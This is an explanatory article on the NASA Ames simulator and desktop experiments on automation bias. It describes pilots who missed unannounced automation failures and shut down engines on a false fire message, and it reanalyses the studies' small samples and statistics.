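# NASA Ames simulator experiments on automation bias in airline pilots

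## The cockpit, the simulators and the two kinds of error

Automation bias is using an automated cue as a substitute for actively seeking and weighing other information. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA Ames Research Center in California, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, gave the term its usual definition in a series of experiments in the 1990s on how people use cockpit computers. They and their colleagues tested airline pilots in flight simulators and students on a much simpler flight-like task on a desktop computer, and planted faults in the automation. Sometimes the computer failed to report an event that the other instruments showed. At other times it gave false information or a wrong instruction. The researchers counted the events that people missed and the wrong instructions that they followed.

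### From dials to screens

Airline cockpit crews shrank as equipment took over their work. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a NASA Ames review of cockpit computers and the crews who use them, describes how better radios replaced the radio operator and automated navigation replaced the navigator. Devices that help manage the flight path and aircraft systems then let airlines fly complex jets with a cockpit crew of two instead of three. By 1991, these two-person jets had been in service for ten years.

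Their most visible feature was the glass cockpit, a flight deck in which computer screens replace most of the separate dials. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* reports that half a dozen cathode ray tubes replaced hundreds of gauges and instruments. Unlike a dial, which always shows its reading, a screen can switch between pages, and computers arrange much of what the crew sees.

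The flight management system (FMS), one of two systems that matter for the experiments, is the onboard computer that stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. Pilots enter the route as a chain of waypoints, which are fixed positions on the map. According to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, the computer then works out bearings, distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, determines when it has reached each waypoint, resets the navigation equipment and sends the aircraft on to the next one. None of these steps checks the route against the air traffic controller's radio instructions. If a wrong value gets into the computer, the aircraft follows it, and the crew will find out only by comparing the display with their clearance (the controller's permission to fly a given route, height or speed).

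The engine indication and crew alerting system (EICAS) displays engine readings and warning messages. The system behind the display monitors the aircraft's equipment, identifies failures and, for many of them, recommends what the crew should do. Earlier cockpits had warning lights and horns but left more of the diagnosis to the crew.

Pilots of these aircraft therefore spend more of a flight monitoring and less of it calculating and steering. A US presidential task force concluded in 1981, in a passage that Billings quotes, that automation on a new version of the DC-9 airliner had changed the number of the pilot's tasks but not their nature. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, sees a much larger change. She argues that the cockpit became a hybrid of a physical world, which pilots read from uncertain cues, and an electronic world, where the intuitive tactics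 that serve them well in the physical one do not work.

Automation does not appear to have made flying more dangerous overall. Billings found that US accident rates had stayed level or fallen since automated aircraft with two-person crews arrived. Crashes of controllable aircraft into the ground dropped sharply after 1975, when airliners began to carry ground proximity warnings. He worried about a smaller class of accidents in which the crew and the automation failed together.

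### Omission and commission

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues define the bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. This definition includes the cause of the error, which an experimenter has to infer. The experimenter can see that a pilot missed an event, but a tired or overloaded pilot would produce the same data.

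An omission error is a failure to respond to an event because the automated aid did not announce it. Billings describes two accidents that seem to fit, one to a Northwest MD-82 at Detroit and one to a Delta 727 at Dallas. Each aircraft had a device to warn the crew if they began a takeoff without setting the aircraft up for it, but procedure still required the crew to check the settings themselves. Apparently neither crew did, and neither device gave a warning. Billings suggests only that having a usually reliable device may have affected how the crews behaved. That caution seems right, since crews can skip a check for reasons unrelated to the device.

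A commission error is the opposite failure, in which a crew follows a wrong automated directive without checking it or despite contrary information. For example, a crew makes this error if it shuts down an engine solely because EICAS displays a fire message, while the engine's temperature and other readings stay normal. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA, Skitka counts two groups as making commission errors, people who never look at the other readings and people who see the contradiction but follow the message anyway. Both groups take the same action, so counting errors cannot distinguish them, and Skitka ran separate studies to do so.

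Checking an alert before acting on it can cause harmful delay. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2007 flight out of St. Louis on which an engine caught fire. The crew broke off the engine-fire checklist several times to attend to other tasks, and US accident investigators blamed the later failures of other systems partly on the delay in steps such as shutting off the fuel. The paper also describes a Qantas A380 that lost an engine in 2010. Its crew spent a long time carrying out instructions from the Airbus counterpart of EICAS, some of them repeatedly, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. They landed safely after deciding to set the instructions aside and find out what still worked. Neither obeying an alert nor doubting it is right on every flight. Experimenters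 can score obedience as an error only because they know that the alert is false.

Researchers can get a baseline for omission errors from a group that works without an automated aid, since people miss things without automation too. Commission errors have no such baseline because, as Skitka points out, they are logically possible only when there is an aid to give the directive.

Many accidents involving automation fit neither definition. In two of Billings's cases, an Aeromexico DC-10 leaving Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore, the automation worked as designed but was in a mode incompatible with safe flight at that moment. Neither case involved a missing alert or a false directive in the sense the experiments require.

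### What pilots reported about themselves

Accidents are rare, and researchers first relied on pilots' voluntary reports to study everyday errors. Pilots can report incidents in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. Incident data suggested to Billings that devices airlines had installed as backups became the primary source of alerts after working reliably for long enough. His main examples are the alarms that warn of a wrong altitude and the takeoff warnings that failed at Detroit and Dallas. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also cites pilots' self-reports as evidence of both omission and commission errors, along with simulator studies of pilots and studies of students doing non-flight tasks.

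Pilots' reports show that these errors happen on real flights, but not how often. Pilots can't report a missed event they never noticed, and they have little reason to report a computer mistake they caught in time. The reports also give the pilots' own explanations, worked out afterwards. To measure how often the errors happen, researchers have to introduce the fault themselves, know exactly when it occurs and watch what the pilot does.

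### Three places to plant a fault

The most realistic setting was the Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator (ACFS) at Ames, a full-mission simulator that reproduces a whole flight with a crew. It stood in the Crew-Vehicle Systems Research Facility, which NASA designed to study how and why aviation errors occur. The ACFS represents a generic airliner rather than a specific model. NASA lists its features as a cab on a motion system with six degrees of freedom, side-stick controls, touch-sensitive electronic checklists, diagrams of the aircraft's systems and an FMS that researchers can customize. The list is undated, so it may include features added after the experiments. An early engineering test, *An Aerodynamic Performance Evaluation of the NASA/Ames Research Center Advanced Concepts Flight Simulator*, found that the simulator's flight model realistically represented the medium-range airliners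 of the time.

This equipment let researchers watch two pilots talk, divide the work and handle an emergency as they would on an airline flight. It could not reproduce real danger, and pilots who enter a simulator probably expect something to go wrong. Full-mission runs are slow and expensive. A planted false alarm is hard to use twice on the same crew, because pilots who have met one will suspect the next. Most of the evidence from a full-mission study about a given fault therefore comes from one event per crew.

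The mini-ACFS was a smaller, part-task version that reproduced only some of the pilot's duties. NASA's *Stone Soup Simulator* describes an Ames part-task laboratory that ran the ACFS software on ordinary graphics workstations. It does not use the name mini-ACFS, so it describes this type of simulator but may not match the one in the experiments exactly. In that laboratory, the pilot sat in a soundproofed room eight feet square, in front of flight displays in the style of the Boeing 747-400, and worked the FMS and autopilot controls on screen with a mouse and a joystick. The simulated aircraft handled roughly like a Boeing 757. Researchers could record the controller's clearances in advance and play them back at the right moment, so that every pilot heard the same words. The computer logged each button press and its time.

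The simulator had no view out of the window, and scenarios usually excluded takeoff and landing. The laboratory had only one pilot station, with a second planned, so each pilot monitored the systems alone, whereas an airline captain always has someone to share the monitoring. This arrangement let the researchers attribute each decision to one person, using displays that a glass-cockpit pilot would recognize.

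The third setting hardly resembles an aircraft. W/PANES ("Workload/PerformANcE Simulation") is desktop software that NASA Ames developed in 1989, and Skitka describes it in detail. It divides the screen into four parts. In the first, the participant uses a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a drifting circle. In the second, a square moves across a map, and when it passes a red or blue triangle, the participant presses the button of the same colour, as a stand-in for a radio call. The third has gauges, and the participant presses a button when one strays into a red zone. The fourth is for the automated monitoring aid (AMA), which announces these events and indicates which button to press.

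W/PANES requires no flying skill, and participants in Skitka's first study had only two five-minute practice trials after their instructions. The task gives experimenters more control than the ACFS does. Each participant faced 100 events in randomized order in a little over an hour, whereas an ACFS crew might face one. Skitka could also tell participants that the AMA sometimes failed but the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they had the information to find the correct answer when the AMA and a gauge disagreed. In a real aircraft, a gauge or its sensor can fail too, so an airline pilot may have a defensible reason to trust the alert over the gauge, unlike a student who has understood the W/PANES instructions.

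### Why pilots and students in tandem

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran student and pilot experiments on the same question at the same time, probably for practical reasons. Airline pilots are the people whose errors matter, and they have years of experience with real alerts. But they are scarce and busy, and a study of a few dozen can detect only large differences between groups. Students are plentiful, and Skitka's first study used 80 undergraduates who took part to meet a course requirement.

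To find out whether an automated aid causes people to miss things, a researcher needs a control group that does the same task without the aid. This is simple with W/PANES, where the experimenter can leave the AMA's corner of the screen blank. It is much harder with a glass cockpit, because a pilot without the FMS and EICAS is in effect flying a different aircraft, one the pilot may not have flown for years.

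If students and pilots show the same pattern, it is less likely to be an accident of the small pilot sample or peculiar to novices. The two groups could still err for different reasons. A student may follow the AMA out of indifference to a dull task, but indifference is a poor explanation for a captain shutting down an engine.

### The people, the money and the order of the studies

Mosier worked at Ames through the San Jose State University Foundation and later moved to San Francisco State University. Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani worked with her on the first simulation, which tested electronic checklists and a false engine fire in 1991 and 1992. Skitka's group in Chicago joined later and ran most of the student experiments. Susan Heers worked at Ames. Mark Burdick's listed affiliation was the University of Illinois in 1996 and Ames in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following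 the Computer* (2000), which brought the work to aviation trade readers. NASA supported the Chicago research through a cooperative agreement with Ames. It also owned the simulators and employed some of the researchers.

Several experiments appeared first as conference papers and later in journals. Mosier, Skitka and K. J. Korte gave a paper on the psychology of flight crews and automation in Washington in 1994. That October, Heers, Marchioro and colleagues (1994) published a one-page paper, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, on whether people use automation more carefully when they expect to answer for their performance. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied the same question in two groups of participants. The main study of glass-cockpit pilots flying alone followed in 1998. Skitka's report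 to NASA covers five further studies, including the comparison of people with and without an automated aid and a test of two-person crews. Skitka (2000) published the crew experiment in a journal as *Automation bias and errors*.

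## The engine-fire simulation with electronic checklists, 1991 to 1992

The earliest Ames simulation began as a test of checklists. A checklist is a written list of settings and actions that a crew works through before each stage of a flight and when something fails. *Intervention Strategies*, a discussion of ways to manage human error in aviation, calls the checklist the most important guardian of the aircraft's safety. Yet it reports that nobody had systematically studied the human factors of checklists before a NASA study in 1990. By then, US accident investigators had cited improper use of checklists in several recent accidents. One proposed remedy was an electronic checklist that would keep track of skipped items.

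NASA Ames installed two versions of such a checklist in the ACFS, and Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared them with a paper checklist. In the winter of 1990, twelve crews from one major airline flew a routine short-haul trip of four legs. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined how the crews made decisions in an engine emergency on the last leg. Segal (1994) used the same videotapes of the flights to study how pilots watch each other work, and gives the fullest account of the set-up in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*.

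### Paper, touch and automatic sensing

Crews in the paper group had a printed card in standard airline format for normal procedures and a booklet for irregular ones. One pilot held the list and read out the items. Nothing on paper alerted the crew if they missed an item.

Both electronic checklists appeared on the lower half of a touchscreen in front of the pilot not flying, who handles the checklists. Items not yet done were white, completed items were green, and skipped or incomplete items were amber. The two versions differed in how an item turned green.

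With the manual-sensed checklist, the pilot had to touch every item. Touching "Flaps 25°", for instance, made the computer check whether the wing flaps were at 25 degrees. If they were, the display moved on to the next item. If not, the item turned amber. At the end of the list, the computer displayed any incomplete items, which the crew had to complete or override.

The automatic-sensed checklist left the pilot much less to do. As soon as the pilot called up a list, the computer scanned all of it and turned the completed items green. It could sense about 70% of the items. The pilot dealt only with incomplete items and those that no sensor could verify, such as notifying the cabin crew.

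Crews normally set up the aircraft first and then use the checklist to confirm the setup. With the manual-sensed version, the pilot is supposed to check the flaps and then touch the item, and the computer then checks the flaps again. With automatic sensing, the item may already be green when the pilot first sees it, which leaves little reason to check the flaps. Degani and Palmer presented evidence of a possible downside to a checklist that fully duplicates the crew's monitoring.

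Segal found that crews using the automatic version completed the checklist that follows engine start significantly faster than both other groups. They completed the taxi checklist significantly faster than the manual-sensed crews and somewhat faster than the paper crews (p = 0.07). Pilots not flying spent similar amounts of time touching and pointing at the automatic and manual-sensed checklists, and Segal suggests that they spent much of this time operating the checklist itself, for example by paging through menus.

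### The crews and the bird strike

The 24 pilots answered posters in their airline's flight operations room and received $12.50 an hour for two days' work. Each flew in their usual position, as captain or first officer. The researchers randomly assigned four crews to each of the three checklists and gave every crew a full day of simulator training before the recorded flights.

To make the simulation realistic, the researchers had air traffic controllers speak to the crews in real time, and one controller used a voice disguiser to play the pilots of other aircraft. A simulator operator played the dispatcher, the mechanic and the flight attendant, and climbed up to the cockpit to hand over paperwork. However, the researchers left the simulator's motion system off, so the crews could hear a damaged engine but not feel the aircraft shake.

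The emergency came on the leg from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Before takeoff, the crew heard a report of birds near the end of the runway. They took off normally. When the aircraft reached a set airspeed, an engine fire light came on for nine seconds and an "Engine Fire" warning sounded. At the same time, the crew of an aircraft that had left from a parallel runway radioed that it had hit birds and wanted to return. There was no other sign of an engine fire, such as a very high temperature.

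Both engines had lost performance, but the right one was much worse. It gave very little thrust, its readings were very low, and the crew could hear a low vibration. Skitka describes the automated monitoring as pointing to one engine and the traditional instruments as pointing to the other. Segal treats shutting down the left engine as the error, so the fire warning must have been for the left engine.

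The left engine was therefore the one to keep running. A crew that shut it down would have to fly back on an engine producing hardly any thrust. Mosier scored crews as performing well if they left both engines on and poorly if they shut one down. All twelve crews landed safely.

The event was an imperfect test of whether crews obey false alarms, because the left engine was damaged and a nine-second warning could have come from a real fire that went out. A crew that shut the engine down chose poorly between two bad engines, a more forgivable error than shutting down a healthy one. Mosier and colleagues removed this ambiguity in their later experiment with pilots flying alone, where the fire message was false.

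### Three crews in four

Six of the twelve crews shut down the left engine. The share rose with each step in automation, and later writers usually cite this result as 25% with paper checklists against 75% with automatic sensing. Segal gives the counts, along with two other measures from the same flights that suggest a different conclusion.

| Checklist | Crews that shut down the left engine | Observer's rating for communication and decision making (out of 5) | Crews among the six fastest back to land |
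|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 4 | 3.88 | 1 of 4 |
| Manual-sensed | 2 of 4 | 3.83 | 3 of 4 |
| Automatic-sensed | 3 of 4 | 4.3 | 2 of 4 |

The percentages count crews. In a single sentence, Aviation Today reported figures of 25% of the "pilots" with paper checklists and 75% of the "crews" with automatic sensing. These figures represent one crew and three crews, respectively, but a reader could think the study tested many individual pilots.

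Fisher's exact test, which suits very small groups, gives the probability of a gap this large if the checklist made no difference. Four of the eight crews in the paper and automatic groups shut down the engine. There are 70 ways to pick which four of eight crews do so, all equally likely if the checklist is irrelevant. In 16 of them, three of the four crews are in the automatic group and one is in the paper group. In one more, all four are in the automatic group. A two-sided test also counts the same splits in the opposite direction:

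p = 2 × (16 + 1) / 70 ≈ 0.49

A gap at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. With four crews in each group, only a split of four against none would have been statistically significant at the 0.05 level (p ≈ 0.03).

Including the manual-sensed crews does not make the difference statistically significant. Five of the eight crews with electronic checklists shut down the engine, compared with one of the four with paper checklists (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.55). The number of crews that shut it down rose from one to two to three across the three groups, but that trend is not significant either (exact test for trend, p ≈ 0.32).

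The result also depends heavily on individual crews. One of the three automatic-sensed crews restarted the engine immediately. If that crew counts as having caught its mistake, the comparison becomes two crews against one, and p rises to 1. These numbers are compatible with the checklists having a large effect or none.

### What the crews discussed

Mosier also counted the items of information that the crews discussed, which bears more directly on why a crew might choose the wrong engine. The average number fell as the checklist became more automated, and the crews that kept both engines running discussed more about the state of the aircraft. An automated checklist that discourages crews from looking further would produce this pattern. However, the evidence comes from the same twelve crews, and Segal criticises Mosier for not running rigorous statistical tests on the findings.

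Segal found that the three groups talked at about the same overall rate (p = 0.73). This does not necessarily contradict Mosier's finding, because Mosier counted only remarks that carried information. Segal suggests that crews with an electronic checklist may have spent some of their talk on how to work it, but did not test this.

The crews that shut down an engine did about 58% of their talking during the emergency, compared with 45% for the crews that kept both running. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the difference in shutdowns between checklists. But Segal could not tell whether the extra talk helped cause the shutdown or followed from it. Shutting down an engine gives a crew another procedure to work through, which would probably lead them to talk more.

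### Acting from memory

Mosier and colleagues also compared carrying out the procedure from memory with carrying it out from the checklist. Pilots memorise the first steps of some emergency procedures so that they can act quickly. Speed matters when an engine is on fire, but a pilot can also complete a memorised sequence before anyone asks whether it is the right one.

The researchers argued that crews gather less information both when they recite memorised steps and when they rely on what the checklist displays about the aircraft's systems instead of on the systems themselves. They concluded that making procedures more automatic in either way "will discourage information gathering" and may lead to dangerous errors. The word "will" is too strong for a study of twelve crews.

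The memory comparison is probably weaker evidence than the checklist comparison. Segal describes random assignment to the three checklists and no separate memory group, so Mosier and colleagues may have regrouped the same crews by how they handled the procedure. If so, the crews who acted from memory may already have differed from the rest. For example, they may have been more confident of the diagnosis, which could explain both the quick action and the lack of discussion.

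There is still a plausible mechanism. *Line pilot performance of memory items*, a later study of pilots carrying out memorised emergency steps, warns that acting before analysing the situation can make it worse and make the original fault harder to identify. It also cites research in which people under stress considered alternatives less effectively and used less of the available data. The shutdown counts do not show whether this happened to the crews at Ames.

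### Other scores for the same flights

An experienced pilot sat in the cockpit throughout and rated every crew. This observer gave the automatic-sensed crews the highest marks for communication, decision making and workload management. During the emergency, the manual-sensed crews rated lowest, and the automatic-sensed crews rated slightly but not significantly higher than the crews using paper checklists. These ratings conflict with Mosier's ranking, in which the automatic-sensed crews came last.

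The observer could see which checklist each crew was using, and may have rewarded smooth teamwork without giving much weight to the crew's choice of engine. Two former airline captains also rated the videotapes, which might have settled the disagreement, but they gave nearly everyone a 3 out of 5, and Segal discarded their scores as useless.

Segal also questions whether crews should be judged by which engine they shut down. The birds struck just after takeoff, and many training programmes advise pilots to solve such problems on the ground when they can. On that view, the best crews were those that landed soonest, and five of the six fastest used an electronic checklist. That is five of eight electronic crews and one of four paper crews, the same split as in the shutdowns, with the same p value of 0.55. The landing times are therefore no stronger as evidence for electronic checklists than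 the shutdowns are as evidence against them. A crew could also land quickly and keep the better engine running, so speed does not excuse shutting that engine down.

A larger sample would have fixed only some of these problems. Every crew received the same fire warning and engine readings, and only the checklist varied, so the experiment could not show whether an automated alert leads crews into errors they would otherwise avoid. It tested only whether crews are less likely to question an alert when the procedure that follows it is automated. Automatic sensing can confirm that the left engine is off, but not that it was the correct engine to shut down. The electronic checklists were also new to the pilots, who had one day to learn them, whereas the paper format was standard at airlines. Unfamiliarity could therefore have caused some of the same errors as automation.

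Boeing adopted electronic checklists for reasons this experiment did not address. *Design of the Electronic Checklist on the Boeing 777 Flight Deck* (1995) presents the new system as a remedy for crew errors with paper checklists. Boorman (2001), making the manufacturer's case, lists errors that it prevents, including skipped checklists and deferred steps that crews forget. The system also queues the correct checklist when the aircraft displays a fault message, which should keep crews from choosing the wrong one, provided the message identifies the right fault. In *The Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use of Electronic Checklists*, written for the UK aviation regulator, Nicholls and Leathley (2000) found that experience with such systems was still limited and that the right design would often vary by aircraft and airline.

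## Airline pilots flying alone: a false engine fire and misloaded clearances

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Susan Heers and Mark Burdick published their main experiment with pilots, a cleaner test than the checklist study. This time the fire message was plainly false. The researchers also planted three failures that triggered no alert, so the same pilots could make both omission and commission errors.

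In 1996, Mosier and colleagues summarised two parallel studies, one with students and one with commercial pilots. The study of commercial pilots appears to be the one published in 1998. If so, both publications describe the same pilots, and the 1998 paper is not an independent replication.

### The pilots and their briefing

The participants were 25 airline pilots who flew glass-cockpit aircraft. Each flew alone in the mini-ACFS, the part-task simulator. According to Aviation Today, the flights went from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the simulator's displays were very similar to those of the Boeing 747-400.

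While preparing for the flights, the pilots were reminded that five indicators of an engine fire were available besides the EICAS message. A pilot who shut down the engine without looking at them could not easily claim not to have known where to look. But the reminder may also have led some pilots to half expect a fire, since it showed that the experimenters had engine fires in mind.

The researchers also varied whether pilots expected to answer for their performance. This had no significant effect, so the error rates below are for all the pilots combined.

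### Three failures without an alert

In one failure, the controller cleared the aircraft to a new altitude, and the automation did not load the clearance correctly. Displays like the 747-400's show the autopilot's target altitude beside the aircraft's actual altitude, so a pilot could catch the fault by comparing the target with the controller's instruction. This takes only a moment, but the pilot has to think of doing it, because a wrong target looks normal on the screen.

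In another event, the automation did not properly execute a change of heading, the direction in which the aircraft points. To catch this fault, the pilot has to check the compass or map display after the turn should have begun and see whether the aircraft is settling on the new heading. A pilot who carefully checks the number entered into the computer could still miss the fault by moving on to another task too early.

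The last was a misloaded radio frequency. Crews change frequency as they pass from one controller to the next, and the pilot could catch the error by comparing the frequency on the radio display with the one the controller had assigned. The error would not affect the aircraft's path. On a real flight, the pilot would probably discover it after calling the next controller and getting no answer.

The pilots missed about 55% of these failures, or about 41 of 75 if all 25 pilots faced all three. Treating the 75 opportunities as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 66%. That interval is too narrow, because a pilot who seldom compares displays with clearances is likely to miss more than one failure. If each pilot either caught all three or missed all three, the effective sample size would be 25 and the interval would widen to about 35% to 75%. The real uncertainty lies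 between these two cases.

Even the low end of that range is a lot of missed failures for professional pilots. But 55% is the chance of missing a failure once it has happened, on these three events in this simulator. Estimating how often airline pilots fly with wrong settings would also require knowing how often the automation misloads a clearance and how often someone else catches the error. Controllers, for example, can see on radar that an aircraft is at the wrong height and query it.

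The artificial setting could have raised or lowered the rate. The pilots met several failures in a few short flights, far more than they would in ordinary work, which should have made them more watchful, but working alone on unfamiliar controls would have had the opposite effect.

A more serious problem with calling these misses automation bias is that the experiment had no group of pilots who did the same work without the automation, so there is no way to tell how many of the misses the automation caused. The experiment assumed, without testing it, that automation makes people less vigilant. Skitka later called this idea a "working assumption" of the group's research and set out to test it with students.

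Pilots may have noticed some of the errors counted as misses. For example, a pilot could have spotted a wrong radio frequency and put off correcting it.

### The engine that was not on fire

The commission event, which was simpler to score, began when the EICAS displayed an engine fire message while the other indicators, such as engine temperature, showed no sign of a fire. Shutting down the engine counted as an error.

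"Virtually all" of the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today; in other accounts of the experiment, every pilot did. The 95% confidence interval for the shutdown rate would be 74% to 99% if, for example, 23 of 25 pilots shut down the engine, and 86% to 100% if all 25 did. In both cases, a large majority of similar pilots would probably do the same in the same situation. This result is much firmer than anything in the checklist study, where the difference between groups was only two crews.

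Most of the pilots had made the wrong decision by the standard they gave on a questionnaire after the flights. They indicated that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

That standard is much easier to apply when answering a questionnaire than when flying. Someone answering at a desk has time to consider what would count as good evidence, and the question itself suggests that the message might be false. During the flight, the pilot had to deal with a fire message alone. The answers show that the pilots knew the principle, but not that they had it in mind when the message appeared or would have endorsed waiting if asked at that moment. A later section discusses whether shutting down the engine was a reasonable response to the risk.

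The experiment also had no real fire for comparison, so it is hard to know how much the false message contributed to the pilots' neglect of the other indicators. A second group of pilots could have seen the same message together with a high engine temperature and the other usual signs of fire. If they shut down the engine just as often and just as quickly, the extra signs would appear to have made no difference. If they acted much faster, the pilots with the false message had probably noticed that something was missing, even though they shut down the engine in the end. A third group, with the signs of fire but no message, would have shown whether pilots could recognise a fire without being told. With only the false message, the experiment measured how often pilots complied with it, but not how well they could tell a true alarm from a false one.

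Each pilot also received only one false directive, and it was one of the most urgent a cockpit computer can issue. Nearly all the pilots followed it, but they may be less likely to follow a wrong recommendation to descend more slowly or change route, when they would have minutes to think and lose little by checking. Skitka's group gave each student in its experiments six false directives, so it could distinguish students who followed every directive from those who followed one or two. A pilot's single engine shutdown could reflect either a habit of deferring to the computer or a response specific to fire.

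### Phantom memory

When the researchers asked the pilots how they had decided, about 67% reported at least one confirming sign of the fire that the simulator had never displayed. The researchers called this phantom memory. The pilots were remembering cues that they would expect to accompany a fire.

Sixty-seven percent cannot be a share of all 25 pilots, since 16 of 25 is 64% and 17 of 25 is 68%. It must be based on fewer pilots, such as 16 of 24 or 14 of 21, perhaps because some did not complete the event or the questions about it. If it was 16 of 24, the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 82%. Phantom memory was common in this group, but the sample is too small to show whether it affects half of pilots or four in five.

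These false memories may explain much of the apparent contradiction in the questionnaire. A pilot who remembers a high temperature as well as the message can sincerely say that a message alone would not justify a shutdown. The contradiction is harder to explain for the remaining third, who reported no such cue. Either they shut down an engine on evidence they themselves considered insufficient, or they had other reasons that the questionnaire did not reveal.

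It matters a good deal whether the false memory formed before or after the pilot decided to shut down the engine. A pilot who expected a high temperature might have glanced at the engine display and misread a normal one. The misreading would then have been part of the decision, and training pilots to look at more instruments might not help, because the pilot did check the display. Alternatively, the pilot might have shut down the engine on the message alone and filled in the supporting evidence later, when asked to explain the decision. In that case the memory played no part in the error. Pilots would give the same answer after the flight either way, so to distinguish the two, researchers would need to record where pilots look, or stop the simulation just before the shutdown and ask what the instruments show.

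The procedure itself could have encouraged some of the false reports. The briefing had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire shortly before they flew, and asking people to explain a shutdown invites them to give good reasons for it. If pilots who saw the message but left the engine running had also remembered extra cues, that would have pointed to the briefing or the questions. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine, however, so there were hardly any others to question.

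Whatever its cause, phantom memory casts doubt on the incident reports that first suggested automation bias. Those reports also rely on memory, and pilots may honestly describe cross-checks they never made, which would make automation bias look rarer than it is. An investigator with a flight recorder can compare the pilot's account with the engine data, but a reader of a confidential report usually has only the account.

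### Does flight experience help?

Ordinary airline experience was not enough to prevent either kind of error. All the participants flew automated airliners professionally, and they still missed more than half of the planted failures. This is good evidence that such errors are not confined to novices.

It is much harder to say whether more experience makes a pilot less prone to these errors. Veterans have had more practice at scanning instruments and may have seen automation go wrong. But they have also watched it work correctly thousands of times, and may have concluded that checking it is mostly wasted effort.

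It also depends on what counts as experience. A captain might have 20,000 flight hours, most of them in older aircraft with dials, while a first officer with 5,000 hours has spent nearly all of them in a glass cockpit. The captain is more experienced by total hours or years of flying, but the first officer may have more experience with automation. If pilots stop checking because of long practice with reliable automation, hours in automated aircraft should matter more than total hours. In a small sample, these measures tend to rise and fall together, along with age, so their effects would be very difficult to separate.

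The shutdowns cannot show whether experience was related to how pilots responded, because virtually all of them shut down the engine. If every pilot did, the correlation between shutdowns and experience is undefined. If one or two did not, it would depend almost entirely on how long those one or two had been flying.

That leaves the omission errors, where each pilot could miss anywhere from none to three of the failures. With 25 pilots, the smallest correlation that is significant at the usual 0.05 level follows from the t distribution with 23 degrees of freedom, whose critical value is 2.069:

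r = 2.069 / √(2.069² + 23) ≈ 0.40

A correlation of 0.40 means that experience accounts for about 16% of the variation between pilots (0.40² = 0.16), which would be a substantial effect for a background characteristic. A study of this size could easily miss smaller effects. If the true correlation were 0.30, the chance of a significant result would be only about 30%. The true correlation would have to be about 0.53 for that chance to reach 80%.

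A finding of "no relation" between experience and errors in this sample would therefore be weak evidence that none exists. Even if the observed correlation were exactly zero, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.40, so experience might reduce errors a fair amount or increase them by as much. A significant result would be only slightly more informative. An observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.69, and researchers who test several measures of experience against several kinds of error have a good chance of finding one such correlation by luck.

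The sample also lacked beginners. All the participants had already qualified to fly glass-cockpit airliners, so the study could only compare experienced pilots with very experienced ones. Any benefit gained in the first few hundred hours of flying would not appear in these data. Skitka's students can't stand in for beginner pilots, because their task was too different.

### One pilot in a two-person cockpit

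The lone pilots lacked a check that might have prevented some of the shutdowns. On an airline flight, one pilot can fly while the other looks into a fault, and crews normally confirm with each other which engine they are about to shut down.

Some of the omission errors could reflect the workload of doing two people's jobs. Pilots short of time might have left the automation unchecked because something else needed attention. They might have caught the wrong altitude with a colleague beside them, but two pilots might also each assume that the other was checking. The experiment cannot show which would happen, and its error rates apply to pilots working alone.

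Six of the twelve two-person crews in the checklist study shut down an engine, compared with nearly all of the lone pilots, but the two groups faced different decisions. The crews had to choose between two damaged engines, while the lone pilots had to decide whether to believe a message. That difference could explain the gap as easily as the presence of a second pilot. Ames later tested two-person crews in the mini-ACFS, but Skitka points out that this simulation had no equivalent group of pilots flying alone.

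## The same task with and without an automated monitor

The pilots who flew alone missed more than half of the planted failures, but without a comparison group nobody could tell how many of those misses the automation had caused. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison with 80 students, half of whom did the W/PANES desktop task with the automated monitoring aid (AMA) and half without it. They published the experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, and it is the first study in Skitka's report to NASA.

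### One hundred events

Each student sat alone in a cubicle with a joystick and a box of buttons and completed eight trials of eight minutes and 20 seconds. The tracking task, in the top right of the screen, ran continuously and needed the steadiest attention. The other tasks consisted of 100 separate events. The student's square passed a coloured triangle on the map 22 times, a single gauge moved into its red zone 56 times, and three gauges did so together 22 times, which required a separate reset button. Gauges returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing, so anyone who concentrated on tracking for too long lost the chance to respond.

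For students with the aid, the AMA's messages in the top left of the screen were correct for 88 events. The AMA gave no message for six others, two of each type. For the remaining six, it gave a false directive that the map or the gauges contradicted. For example, when three gauges were in the red, the reset button was the correct one, but the AMA might direct the student to a different button.

The experimenters had told the aided students that only the AMA could be wrong, and afterwards they all remembered that the gauges were accurate. Three of the 40 described the AMA as completely reliable, but they also estimated that it had failed some of the time, so Skitka kept them in the analysis.

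Skitka counted a miss only if the student made no response, since even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. A commission error meant pressing the button specified in the false directive.

### Misses and false directives

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from Skitka's published variance, runs from about 1.6 to 2.9 events, so chance is very unlikely to have produced a difference this large. The degrees of freedom Skitka reports for this test imply 64 participants, but this is probably a misprint, because the result fits her means and variance only if the test covers 79 students, as her other tests do.

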